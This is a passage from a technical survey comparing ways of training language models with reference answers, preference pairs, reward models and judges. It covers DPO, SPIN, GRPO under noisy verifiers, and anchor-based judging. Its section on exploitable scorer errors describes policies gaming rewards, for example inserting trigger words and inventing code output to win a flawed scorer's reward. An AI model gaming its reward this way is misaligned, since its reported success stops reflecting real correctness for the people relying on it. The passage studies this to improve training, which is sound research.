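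The loss depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected answers, so it can fall while both become less probable. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. They trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never" on a single question. The probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that became more probable. Their analysis predicts more displacement when the model represents the two answers similarly.

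### Five points of comparison

| | Reward from a reference answer | Reward model, then RL | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored data | A question and a reference answer | A question, two answers and a label | A question, two answers and a label |
| Answers the policy learns from | Its own current rollouts | Its own current rollouts | The stored answers, which may come from other models |
| One fixed comparator for all answers to a question | Yes | No | No |
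| Meaning of one label | The rollout agrees with a known text, or beats it | One answer is better than the other | One answer is better than the other |
| New judgments for 8 rollouts | 8 with one anchor | None, since the reward model scores them | None, since training draws no rollouts |

The source of the answers matters because a policy can make mistakes that the stored answers don't contain. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that DPO has no preference signal for an answer that never appears in a pair. If the policy tends to say that the Moon orbits the Sun and no stored answer says so, DPO can correct this only by accident. Under GRPO, the error appears in the rollouts and gets a low reward. Developers can reduce the difference by building DPO pairs from fresh samples of the policy, though these samples become less representative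 of its answers as training proceeds.

Comparing every rollout with the same anchor puts the rollouts on a common scale. If one rollout beats the anchor and another loses to it, the first gets the higher reward even though no judge has compared the two directly. But win-or-lose verdicts against a single anchor only divide the rollouts into two groups. Judging all pairs among eight rollouts can rank all of them, though it takes 28 judgments instead of 8.

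The two methods also differ in when developers pay for judgments. Ziegler and colleagues used 60,000 human choices to train a summarization policy on 2 million sampled answers, because the reward model could score new answers without more human labels. An anchor reward needs a new judgment for each answer. Using a language model as the judge makes this affordable, but the total cost grows with the length of training, while developers pay for a set of labeled pairs once, however often they reuse it.

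When the stored answers are weak, the most important difference is that a preference pair can't show whether both answers are good or both are bad. Under the Bradley-Terry model, scores of 2 and 1 produce the same preferences as scores of −8 and −9. Rafailov and colleagues state the general result that adding any amount to the scores leaves every preference unchanged if the amount depends only on the question. Bad pairs are common in practice. According to *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024), about 80% of the preferred answers in one dataset came from models weaker than the one being trained.

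Such pairs can still be useful. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, tested this by counting the bold section headings in a model's answers. The model initially wrote 5.9 on average. Supervised fine-tuning on answers with three headings lowered this to 4.4. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two instead raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. The pairs favored more headings but didn't specify how many. A reward for matching a three-heading reference would have pulled the model toward three.

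The effect also holds for ordinary answer quality. Geng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to prefer a 3-billion-parameter model's answers to a 1.5-billion-parameter model's. Its average score over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, about the same as with a dataset built from much stronger models' answers (63.0). But a gap in quality isn't always enough. Training on pairs that ranked a 72-billion-parameter model's answers above those of 32- or 14-billion-parameter models from the same family made the trained model worse, and the researchers could only guess why.

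GRPO also ignores the absolute level of reward, but if every rollout in a group is wrong and a reliable matcher scores them against a correct reference answer, the group gives no signal. A preference pair always has a winner, so training still favors one answer even when both are wrong.

### Self-play fine-tuning

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) makes preference pairs out of ordinary reference answers, without a labeler or a judge. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, start from a model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning on the reference answers. In each iteration, the current policy $\pi_t$ writes an answer $y'$ to every question. The training code pairs $y'$ with the reference answer $y$ and always marks the reference as preferred. The next policy is the one that minimizes

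$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPIN}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell\left(\lambda \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \lambda \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)}{\pi_t(y' \mid x)}\right)\right], \qquad \ell(t) = \log(1+e^{-t}).$$

This is the DPO loss with $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$ and the previous iteration's policy as the reference policy. The new policy then generates the next round of rejected answers.

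Chen and colleagues prove that further training can't lower the loss once the policy's distribution over answers equals that of the reference data. If $y$ and $y'$ come from the same distribution, the two logarithms have the same average for any new policy, so the gap between them averages zero. Because the function $\ell$ is convex, its average is then at least $\ell(0)$, its value at the average gap. The current policy already achieves $\ell(0)$, because both of its logarithms are zero, so no other policy can do better. Conversely, while the two distributions differ, there is some $\lambda$ for which the current policy isn't optimal. The proof assumes that the model can reproduce the data distribution, and it concerns the ideal minimum, which a real training run may not reach.

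They also derive what one perfectly optimized iteration does:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}.$$

SPIN has the form of a preference method, but it behaves like a reward for matching the reference. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the first appears 80% of the time in the reference data but only 20% of the time in the policy's output. With $\lambda = 2$, the policy's probability of giving the first answer rises from 20% to 50%, then to 67% and 74%, approaching 80%. The rule doesn't measure quality, so the policy shifts away from the second answer at the same rate even if that answer is better.

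SPIN assumes that the reference is the better answer in each pair, and nobody checks. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that for a nontrivial share of questions the reference may be no better than the model's own answer, or partly worse. In older work on summarization, Ziegler and colleagues' labelers preferred the trained model's summaries to the human-written references, though they may have been using copied sentences as a quick sign of accuracy. Marking those references as preferred would have contradicted the labelers on many pairs.

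In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the average benchmark score rose by 2.66 points in the first iteration and 1.32 in the second, and later gains approached zero. This fits the theorem, but gains shrink in most kinds of training, and benchmark scores don't measure how close the policy came to the reference data. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed target limits how much the method can improve a model.

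SPIN can also become unstable near its target. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a sample matches the reference word for word, the two logarithms cancel and the loss is constant, so every policy is equally good for that pair. This condition is stricter than equal distributions, where individual samples still differ from their references. The paper's remedy adds a third answer, written by the initial model, and trains the policy to prefer its recent answers to that one. *SPACE* (2025) also reports unstable convergence in SPIN and proposes a version that provably converges, though still to the distribution of the reference data.

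### References as an aid to labeling

A second hybrid uses the reference to judge answers rather than as one of the answers in the pair. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) first fine-tunes a model on reference answers written by DeepSeek-V3. The model then writes five answers to each of 60,000 questions. The same model judges these answers by comparing all ten pairings of the five, with the reference in view. The answer with the best average result becomes the preferred one, the worst becomes the rejected one, and DPO trains on that pair. This takes 600,000 judgments, and it worked better than the same procedure with a judge that didn't see the references.

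Both answers now come from the policy, and the label comes from a comparison instead of an assumption, so an answer that is better than the reference can win. The judge's instructions to discourage material that goes beyond the reference partly counteract this. A judge that follows them closely could mark down an answer for explaining more than the reference does.

### One question under three methods

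The Moon question shows how the methods differ. The reference is again "The Moon spins once in each orbit of the Earth", and the four rollouts are the same as before. A repeats the reference, B paraphrases it, C replaces "Earth" with "Sun", and D adds that tides slowed the Moon's spin until it matched the orbit.

For the anchor reward, suppose the judge gives 1 for a win over the reference, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Rollouts A and B tie, C loses and D wins, so the rewards are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 1. For DPO, the training code pairs each rollout with the reference and marks the reference as preferred, as in SPIN. With $\beta = 0.1$, each pair starts with a weight of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The reward model scores the rollouts without using the reference. Suppose its scores are 1.0, 0.8, 0.2 and 2.0, which GRPO turns into advantages.

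The table shows training's initial push on each rollout. A plus sign means training makes the rollout more probable. The sizes of the pushes are comparable only within a column.

| Rollout | GRPO with the reference as anchor | DPO with the reference preferred | GRPO with a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: same words | 0 | +0.15 | 0 |
| B: paraphrase | 0 | −0.05 | −0.31 |
| C: wrong | −1.41 | −0.05 | −1.23 |
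| D: better | +1.41 | −0.05 | +1.54 |

DPO gives the paraphrase, the false answer and the better answer the same negative weight, because each is paired with the reference as the preferred answer. Answer A has the same text as the reference, so it gains from those three pairs. Its own pair has no effect because the preferred and rejected answers are identical.

The effect on individual words is more varied. Where two answers in a pair begin with the same words, their effects on those words cancel, so only the words after the split contribute to the update. The pair with C therefore correctly trains the policy to raise the probability of "Earth" and lower that of "Sun", although likelihood displacement could still lower both. The pair with D splits after "Earth", where the reference stops and D goes on to explain, so it trains the policy to leave out the explanation.

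The reward model does well here only because its invented scores are good. If it missed the change from "Earth" to "Sun" and gave C the same 1.0 as A, the advantages would be −0.43 for A, −0.85 for B, −0.43 for C and +1.71 for D. The false answer, C, would then have a higher advantage than the true paraphrase, B, and the method has no stored answer to check the scores against.

Now suppose the stored reference is "The Moon does not spin". The reward model's scores don't change. Under the anchor reward, A, B and D beat the reference. If the judge calls C a tie because both statements are false, the advantages are +0.58 for the three true answers and −1.73 for C, so the bad reference does no harm. If the judge decides C wins too, all four rewards are equal and the policy learns nothing. DPO lowers all four rollouts by 0.05 each and raises "The Moon does not spin" by 0.20, even though the policy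 never wrote it.

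## What theory predicts when the reference is weak

Simple algebra predicts that random scoring errors mostly slow training down, as long as correct answers still earn more than incorrect ones. It also predicts that a wrong reference answer can train the policy away from correct answers, and that an anchor that is too easy to beat gives the policy little to learn from.

### Random scoring errors

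Suppose the policy answers a question correctly with probability $p$. The scorer gives a reward of 1 to a correct answer with probability $t$ and to an incorrect answer with probability $f$. All other answers get 0. The average reward is

$$tp + f(1-p) = f + (t-f)\,p.$$

A more accurate policy gets more reward only if $t$ is greater than $f$. If the two are equal, the reward carries no information about correctness. If $t$ is smaller, the policy gets more reward by being wrong more often. The difference $J = t - f$ is called Youden's index. In the comparison on MATH problems that Gupta and Joshi cite, $J$ was 0.90 for the matcher and 0.84 − 0.34 = 0.50 for the judge.

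GRPO turns rewards into advantages, and the threshold stays in the same place. Let $m = f + Jp$ be the mean reward and $s = \sqrt{m(1-m)}$ its standard deviation. A correct rollout's average reward is above the mean by $t - m = J(1-p)$, and an incorrect rollout's is below it by $m - f = Jp$. The average gap between their advantages is therefore

$$\frac{J(1-p) + Jp}{s} = \frac{J}{s}.$$

When $p$ is 0.5, this gap is 2 for a perfect scorer, 1.80 for the matcher and 1.02 for the judge.

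Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out how $p$ changes over training. Let $z = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$ be the log-odds of a correct answer. A correct rollout with advantage $A$ moves $z$ in proportion to $A(1-p)$, and an incorrect one moves it in proportion to $-Ap$. Averaged over rollouts, $z$ moves by $p(1-p)\,J/s$. A small change in $z$ changes $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times as much. With learning rate $\eta$ and $n$ counting training steps, this gives

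$$\frac{dp}{dn} = \eta\,\frac{J}{s}\,\big[p(1-p)\big]^2.$$

Every factor except $J$ is positive, so accuracy rises toward 100% if $J > 0$, falls toward zero if $J < 0$, and has no tendency to rise or fall if $J = 0$. Rad and colleagues call this "rate, not fate", because errors that leave $J$ positive change how fast the model learns but not the accuracy it approaches.

The result assumes that the scorer's errors depend only on whether the answer is correct, and that training takes small steps on fresh rollouts with no KL penalty. It also assumes that the groups are large enough for their means and standard deviations to be close to the true values. The policy must sometimes get the question right at the start, because if $p = 0$, training cannot change it.

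Rad and colleagues tested the threshold by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems. They used unit tests to check whether each program was correct, then flipped some of the rewards at random. The model started at about 12.8% accuracy on held-out problems.

| $J$ | $f$ | $t$ | Accuracy after 1,410 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
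| 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2% |

The threshold appears where the formula predicts. The collapse at $J = -0.1$ is surprisingly steep, and Rad and colleagues suggest that overlong programs, which automatically scored zero, may have lowered the real $J$. The runs were too short to show whether the noisy ones would eventually have caught up.

Two of the rows have the same $J$ of 0.3, but false positives did more harm than false negatives. In the formula, the difference comes from $s$. At 12.8% accuracy, $J/s$ is 1.56 for the scorer that only makes false negatives and 0.68 for the one that only makes false positives. The order reverses once $p$ passes 0.5, so false negatives should do more harm when the policy is usually right. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* found false negatives more harmful in runs on grade-school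 mathematics with two small Qwen models. That would fit the formula if those models were right more than half the time.

The same study found that a gap in accuracy remained even with much more compute. This counts against a loose reading of "rate, not fate", in which more compute can always make up for a poor scorer. The result tests the formula less directly, because the researchers added rollouts per question, while the formula concerns the number of steps.

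Rad and colleagues estimate that $J = 0.5$ requires roughly twice as many steps, but the slowdown gets worse as training goes on. Near perfect accuracy, rewards from a perfect scorer have a tiny standard deviation $s$, and dividing by it keeps the advantages large. A scorer that sometimes rejects correct answers keeps $s$ well above zero, so the error rate after $n$ steps shrinks like $1/n$ instead of $1/n^2$. With $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.4$, the policy needs about 3 times as many steps as with a perfect scorer to reach 1% error, and over 9 times as many to reach 0.1%.

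A KL penalty changes the end point too. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, use the known best policy for a KL-penalized objective, the same starting point as DPO. Maximizing the average advantage with penalty weight $\beta$ multiplies the reference policy's odds of a correct answer by $e^{J/(\beta s)}$. Training settles where

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{1-p_{\text{ref}}}\; e^{J/(\beta s)}.$$

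They prove that random errors always lower this resting point, though it stays above the reference policy's accuracy if $J > 0$. For example, if the reference policy is right 20% of the time and $\beta$ is 1, training with a perfect scorer raises accuracy to 68%, while a scorer with $t = 0.75$ and $f = 0.25$ raises it to only 41%. At the weight of 0.04 used in *DeepSeekMath*, however, the exponent is at least 25 for $J = 0.5$, and both resting points are almost 100%. The formula assumes that each round of training fully optimizes its objective, which real runs don't do. Even so, it suggests that with a light penalty, lost accuracy is more likely to come from a limited number of steps than from a lower resting point.

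### Correcting the rewards

If developers know $t$ and $f$, they can remove the bias. They replace the recorded reward $r$ with

$$\hat r = \frac{r - f}{t - f}.$$

A correct answer's recorded reward averages $t$, so its corrected reward averages 1, while an incorrect answer's corrected reward averages 0. With the judge's error rates from the MATH comparison, an accepted answer gets a corrected reward of 1.32 and a rejected one gets −0.67. The corrected rewards are right on average, but individual rewards are still often wrong.

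Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, call this a backward correction. They also derive a forward correction, which reweights the rollouts so that the average update points in the same direction as it would without errors. It needs only the false-negative rate, $1 - t$. To see why, suppose each rollout has weight $r - t$. Correct answers then have an average weight of 0 and incorrect ones have $f - t = -J$, so training pushes against incorrect answers on average, and the weights can be computed without knowing $f$.

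These corrections have no effect in GRPO when applied directly to the rewards, because both $\hat r$ and $r - t$ only shift or rescale the recorded reward, and GRPO's normalization undoes that. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore change the normalization. One version uses Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The other divides by an estimate of the standard deviation that the rewards would have had without errors.

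When $J$ is positive and the errors are random, the uncorrected update points in the right direction on average but is too small. In Dr. GRPO, the corrected reward minus its group mean is the uncorrected difference divided by $J$. If $J$ is the same for every question, the correction has the same effect as a higher learning rate for the reward part of the objective. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) also describes Cai and colleagues' correction as effectively a change in learning rate. The correction also magnifies noise, multiplying the variance of the rewards by $1/J^2$, which is 4 when $J$ is 0.5 and 100 when it is 0.1.

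Developers also need trusted answers to measure the error rates. El Mansouri and colleagues set aside 20% of their training questions, about 1,500 on the grade-school dataset GSM8K, and altered half of the correct answers to produce wrong ones. By their bound, this estimates $J$ to within about 0.11 with 95% confidence, or roughly a fifth of its value for the two reward models they tested. A scorer may be worse at spotting the policy's own mistakes than these artificial ones. Cai and colleagues instead estimate the false-negative rate during training by having a small language model recheck answers that the matcher rejected.

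Zhu and Kang object that both methods assume errors occur independently and at known rates. But a rule-based matcher that rejects 1/2 when the key lists 0.5 will reject it every time. Errors in the reference answers also depend on the question, and Zhu and Kang found that the forward correction didn't help with them even when given the true error rate.

### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

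When errors depend on what the rollout contains, $t$ and $f$ change during training. Suppose a flawed scorer always accepts answers that contain a certain word, and only 1% of wrong answers contain it at first. Then $f$ is 0.01 and $J$ is 0.99, so the scorer looks almost perfect. But a rollout with the word always earns 1, while one without it earns 1 only when it is correct. As long as the policy makes mistakes, rollouts with the word earn more on average, so training makes the word more common. Once every rollout contains it, all the rewards are equal and learning stops.

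Egashira and colleagues separate such systematic errors from random ones because the initial error rate doesn't predict how training with systematic errors will end. Accuracy stops rising if the trigger doesn't interfere with solving the problem, but collapses if the trigger comes with worse answers. In their arithmetic experiments, accuracy stopped rising when they rewarded the word "Certainly", because the policy opened with the word and then mostly reasoned correctly. Accuracy collapsed when they rewarded the word "python", because the policy wrote code and invented its output.

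Systematic false negatives are usually less harmful, because the policy can still earn the reward by giving correct answers that avoid whatever the scorer wrongly rejects. In one of Egashira and colleagues' runs, the scorer rejected a common way of typesetting equations. The policy stopped using it, then learned at nearly the normal rate.

Gupta and Joshi note that there is still no equation like Rad and colleagues' for errors that a policy can exploit under GRPO.

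### A wrong reference answer

A wrong reference answer is a systematic error too. Suppose the reference answer to a question is wrong and the policy produces eight rollouts. Five give the true answer, two give the reference answer, and one gives a different wrong answer. A reliable matcher rewards only the two that agree with the reference, so the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} = 0.43$.

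| Answer | Rollouts | Reward | Advantage, wrong key | Advantage, correct key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | 5 | 0 | −0.58 | +0.77 |
| Answer in the wrong key | 2 | 1 | +1.73 | −1.29 |
| Other wrong answer | 1 | 0 | −0.58 | −1.29 |

The reward column shows the rewards from grading against the wrong key. The update makes the key's answer more probable and the true answer less probable, even though most of the rollouts were right. The true answer and the other wrong answer have the same advantage, but the true answer appears five times as often, so its log-odds relative to the other answers fall faster. If training continued on this question alone with small steps and no KL penalty, the policy would end up always giving the key's answer.

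The error threshold explains why an average error rate can hide this. On this question the matcher never rewards a correct answer, so $t$ is 0, and it rewards two of the three incorrect rollouts, so $f$ is 0.67. That gives $J = -0.67$. Suppose one key in ten is wrong in this way, the other nine are right, and the policy is equally accurate on all ten questions. Over the whole dataset, $t$ is 0.9 and $f$ is 0.07, so $J$ is 0.83, well above zero. The policy still learns the wrong answer on one question in ten, unless training on the other questions prevents it.

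Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call a wrong key active if the policy can produce its answer and inactive if it can't, in which case the question teaches nothing. Formally, they draw the line at a probability of exactly zero, but a language model gives almost every possible answer some tiny probability. In practice, what matters is whether the answer turns up among the rollouts. If the policy gives the key's answer with probability $k$, a group of $G$ rollouts misses it with probability

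$$(1-k)^G.$$

When $k$ is 1%, a group of 8 rollouts has no match 92% of the time, and a group of 64 has none 53% of the time. Larger groups are more likely to include a rare correct answer, but they are also more likely to include a match to a wrong key, so more wrong keys affect training. A single match among 64 rollouts gets an advantage of +7.9.

The source of the wrong keys therefore matters. A typing error usually produces an answer that no rollout will match, whereas a key written by a similar model is much more likely to contain an error that the policy also makes. A high training reward is no evidence that the keys are right, since a model that Zhu and Kang trained with only its own wrong answers as keys received 149% more reward on average than it did with correct keys.

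The table treats the question in isolation, but the policy uses the same weights for all questions. Learning to solve questions with correct keys can make the true answer more probable on a question with a wrong key. Yang and colleagues derive when this effect wins early in training. Let $\rho$ be the share of questions with wrong keys. Let $G_c$ and $G_n$ be the average sizes of the advantages on questions with correct and wrong keys. The coupling $\gamma$ measures how much raising the true answer on the first kind of question also raises it on the second. The true answer gains on the wrong one if

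$$\gamma(1-\rho)\,G_c > \rho\,G_n, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \rho < \frac{\gamma G_c}{\gamma G_c + G_n}.$$

If $G_c$ and $G_n$ are equal, the limit is 33% wrong keys when the coupling is 0.5 and 9% when it is 0.1. The proof assumes that the coupling is positive and that the policy initially prefers the true answer to the wrong one in the key. Developers are unlikely to know $\gamma$ in advance, so the formula is more useful as an explanation than as a safety limit.

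An incomplete key, such as the one that lists 3 but not −3, trains the policy to stop giving a correct answer. Listing both answers wouldn't necessarily preserve both, however. Rad and colleagues show that GRPO favors whichever correct way of answering is most common at the start, and in their model it eventually replaces the rest. An incomplete key that lists only the rarer answer can make the policy adopt that one instead.

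### Anchors that are too easy or too hard to beat

Now suppose a judge compares each rollout with an anchor and gives 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Let $w$ be the probability that a rollout wins, and assume that the verdicts are independent. A reward of 0 or 1 equals its own square, so the variance is

$$w - w^2 = w(1-w).$$

This is largest at $w = 0.5$ and shrinks toward zero at either end. A group of $G$ rollouts carries no signal if all of them win or all of them lose, which happens with probability

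$$w^G + (1-w)^G.$$

| Chance of a win | Reward variance | No signal from 8 rollouts | No signal from 16 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.8% | 0.003% |
| 0.80 | 0.16 | 17% | 3% |
| 0.95 | 0.048 | 66% | 44% |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 92% | 85% |

The formula is symmetric, so an anchor that the policy beats 5% of the time wastes as many groups as one it beats 95% of the time. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) defines a measure of this waste, the fraction of questions whose rollouts don't all get the same reward. Developers can compute it from the training log without knowing how good the anchors are.

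Training can be slow even with an accurate judge. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that when the reward has low variance under the starting policy, the true quality of the answers improves slowly, however accurate the reward is. A less accurate reward model can therefore improve the policy faster if its rewards vary more. The paper also shows that different starting policies can need different reward models. Its theorem covers ordinary policy-gradient training on rewards from a reward model, but the same reasoning applies to anchors. The same anchor can beat about half of one policy's rollouts and lose to nearly all of another's, so the reward varies much less for the second policy.

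*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) found a similar pattern in evaluation, where benchmarks rank models by comparing each one with a fixed anchor. Of the 22 anchors tested, the best and worst models were poor anchors because nearly every comparison with them went the same way.

GRPO's normalization hides the problem until every rollout in a group gets the same verdict. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) gives the sum of the absolute advantages in a group as $2G\sqrt{\hat w(1-\hat w)}$, where $G$ is the number of rollouts and $\hat w$ is the fraction that won. For eight rollouts, the sum is 8 with four wins, 5.3 with seven and 0 with eight, so a group with one loss still has about two thirds of the effect of an evenly split group.

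That effect is concentrated on the one loser. With seven wins and one loss, the winners each get +0.38 and the loser gets −2.65. If the loser really is worse than the anchor, this is useful. If the judge made a mistake, this pushes the policy strongly away from a good reply.

As the anchor gets easier to beat, a larger share of the losing verdicts are mistakes. Suppose the judge gives the wrong verdict 5% of the time. If 30% of the rollouts are truly worse than the anchor, 11% of the losing verdicts are mistakes. If only 1% are worse, 84% are mistakes. Random mistakes cancel out over many groups and mainly add noise, but if the judge tends to reject replies for being short or plain, training teaches the model to avoid such replies. With an unbeatable anchor, the mistakes are undeserved wins, and a single one among eight rollouts gets an advantage of +2.65.

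Adding a second anchor can help a great deal. Suppose the policy beats one anchor 95% of the time and another 50% of the time, and the reward is the number of wins. If the verdicts are independent, a rollout has two wins with probability 0.475, one with probability 0.5 and none with probability 0.025. The chance that all eight rollouts have the same number of wins is

$$0.475^8 + 0.5^8 + 0.025^8 \approx 0.65\%,$$

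compared with 66% for the easy anchor alone. The easy anchor adds little here. One well-matched anchor is enough to keep the question useful.

### Two kinds of ceiling

When the reward measures how well an answer matches the reference, no answer can score higher than the reference, even a better one. SPIN has a similar limit, since it converges to the distribution of the reference data. More rollouts or a better judge don't remove this limit, because the reference is still the target.

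A comparison reward keeps rising as a reply improves beyond the anchor, but the gains become very small. In the Bradley-Terry model, a reply whose score is $L$ above the anchor's wins with probability $w = \sigma(L)$. This probability rises with $L$ at the rate $w(1-w)$, which approaches zero as $w$ approaches 1.

| Lead over the anchor | Chance of a win | Gain per unit of improvement |
|---|---|---|
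| 0 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 |

When the policy is far ahead of the anchor, the gain shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 for each further unit of lead. If progress is proportional to the gain, each unit takes about 2.7 times as long as the one before. The policy can go well beyond the anchor, but at some point the judge's mistakes outnumber the real losses. New anchors can restore the signal, whereas with a matching reward, better reference answers are needed to raise the target.

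Wang and colleagues argue that rewards built from rankings can improve a policy further than scores from a conventional reward model. This is plausible when the judge ranks replies better than it scores them. But with a fixed set of anchors, a reply that beats all of them gets the maximum reward, so the signal fades as it does with one anchor.

A short, correct key sets a much looser limit than a long reference text. If the key to the cube question is 12, the reward depends only on whether the rollout ends in 12. Let $c$ stand for the reasoning. The average reward is

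$$\sum_c \pi(c \mid x)\,\pi(12 \mid x, c),$$

so training favors reasoning that leads to 12 more reliably. Suppose the policy sometimes counts the edges one by one and gets 12 in 70% of attempts. At other times it multiplies 6 faces by 4 edges, halves the result because each edge belongs to two faces, and gets 12 in 99% of attempts. The second method earns more, even if the person who wrote the key counted on their fingers. The key doesn't contain that person's reasoning, so the policy can't be held to its quality.

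Checking only the final answer rewards the policy for being right more often, but not for any other improvement. If a clear proof and a muddled one both always reach 12, they get the same reward, as does a lucky guess of 12. The policy learns nothing from a question it never gets right, so Rad and colleagues argue that this kind of training mainly strengthens reasoning the model can already produce. However, their equation treats each question separately. A method learned on easier questions can make it possible for the policy to get a harder one right for the first time, and it can then be rewarded on that question too.

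## Training experiments that compare references with other signals

The equations predict which way a weak reference pushes the policy, but not how well training with a reference works compared with training with an exact verifier, a trained reward model or a judge that sees no reference. Several research groups have compared these signals by training models on them. Most used references from experts or strong models, so their results mainly show what a good reference can do. One group also repeated its training with weaker references.

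### A critic that learns with the policy

A policy can learn to exploit a fixed judge. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, therefore train the judge, which they call a critic, together with the policy. Their method, RARO, needs only questions and expert answers. The critic receives the expert's answer and the policy's answer without labels, reasons about them, and then either picks one as the expert's or declares a tie. A single language model serves as both policy and critic, and a version of GRPO trains it in both roles.

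The rewards for mathematics were as follows.

| Critic's verdict | Critic's reward | Policy's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Declares a tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| Picks the policy's answer | 0 | 1 |

A critic that is 70% sure which answer is the expert's gets an average reward of 0.7 by picking it, which is more than it gets for calling a tie. Below 55% confidence, calling a tie gives a higher average reward. For poems, the critic's reward for a tie was 0.5, the same as the average for a blind guess.

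The tie option matters most when the policy has become as good as the expert. Without it, the critic would have to guess, so half the rollouts would get 1 and half 0 at random, and GRPO would update the policy on that noise. If the critic outputs a tie every time, all the rollouts get 0.6 and training does not change the policy.

The researchers tested the parts of the design on DeepMath, a collection of about 103,000 mathematics problems, using a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Accuracy fell from 41.3% to 38.6% without the tie, and to 36.9% when the critic judged each answer alone instead of comparing it with the expert's. Judging answers alone also made the policy's rewards much more erratic. The evidence for the tie is weaker than the evidence for the comparison. With 635 test problems, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so if the errors are independent, the difference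 between two accuracies has a standard error of 2.7 points, as large as the tie's apparent effect.

Other changes lowered accuracy more. When the critic gave its verdict without reasoning first, it ended up always declaring a tie, and accuracy was 35.9%. Accuracy was lowest, at 35.4%, when the critic trained only on recent answers. It then forgot the policy's older tricks, and the policy went back to using them. In the full method, half of the critic's training pairs come from a store of all past answers.

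The main experiments compared RARO with other ways of using the same expert answers. In the Countdown puzzle, the model combines four numbers to make 24. For poetry, the table gives the share of comparisons in which GPT-5, the judge, preferred the model's poem to the expert's.

| Training signal | DeepMath, 7B | Countdown, 1.5B | Poems, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 44.2% | 2.0% | 1.2% |
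| Supervised fine-tuning | 42.3% | 40.7% | 5.9% |
| Iterative DPO, best of three rounds | 36.9% | 40.4% | 5.1% |
| Likelihood of the expert's answer | 49.3% | 2.2% | 3.9% |
| RARO | 57.5% | 54.4% | 25.0% |
| True verifier | 66.2% | 57.7% | none exists |

On DeepMath, RARO achieved about 60% of the verifier's improvement. Both methods used the same stored answers, but the verifier is given the key, while the RARO critic has to infer which of two answers it is. When answers can be checked, hiding which one is the key discards useful information. If the policy's answer matches the key, the critic can detect the match and declare a tie. If they differ and the problem is too hard for the critic, a tie is still its best choice, and the policy's wrong answer earns the same 0.6 as a right one. This was probably common, since the 1.5-billion-parameter model's critic settled at about 70% ties, while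 the finished policy solved only 41% of the test problems.

RARO came closer to the verifier on Countdown, where anyone can check an expression by computing it. It also has an advantage over exact matching there, because the reference gives only one solution to a puzzle that may have several. A critic that does the arithmetic can declare a tie between two different correct expressions, whereas a program that compared their text would reject the policy's answer.

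Supervised fine-tuning and DPO might have done better than the table shows if they had been given fuller data. The researchers discarded DeepMath's worked solutions, so supervised fine-tuning trained the model to state a result without deriving it. The DPO runs started from that fine-tuned model and always marked the expert's answer as preferred, as SPIN does. When the policy's short answer was already right, the pair could contain the same result twice and provide no training signal.

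GPT-5 wrote each poetry prompt from the expert's poem, so the expert's poem was bound to fit the prompt. This probably lowered every model's win rate. RARO was still far ahead of the other methods, though its rewards oscillated during poetry training but not during mathematics training. The critic also seems to have limited skill at choosing between poems. When it picked the best of 16 candidate answers in a knockout tournament, accuracy on DeepMath rose from 57.8% to 68.4%, but the win rate for poems stayed at 25.0%.

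Training the critic adds some training time. A step on DeepMath took 330 seconds with RARO and 250 with the verifier. RARO also needed more steps on Countdown, because the critic has to learn to tell the answers apart before its judgments are useful.

### How much a reference helps a judge

Shi and colleagues use different models to write the references and to judge the answers. They first measured whether a reference makes a judge more accurate, using 1,385 pairs of answers for which humans had picked the better one. Eleven open models judged every pair in both orders, with and without a reference answer from GPT-4o.

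| Judge | Agreement with humans, no reference | With a GPT-4o reference |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 61.2% | 69.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 72.3% | 77.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 83.3% | 82.4% |
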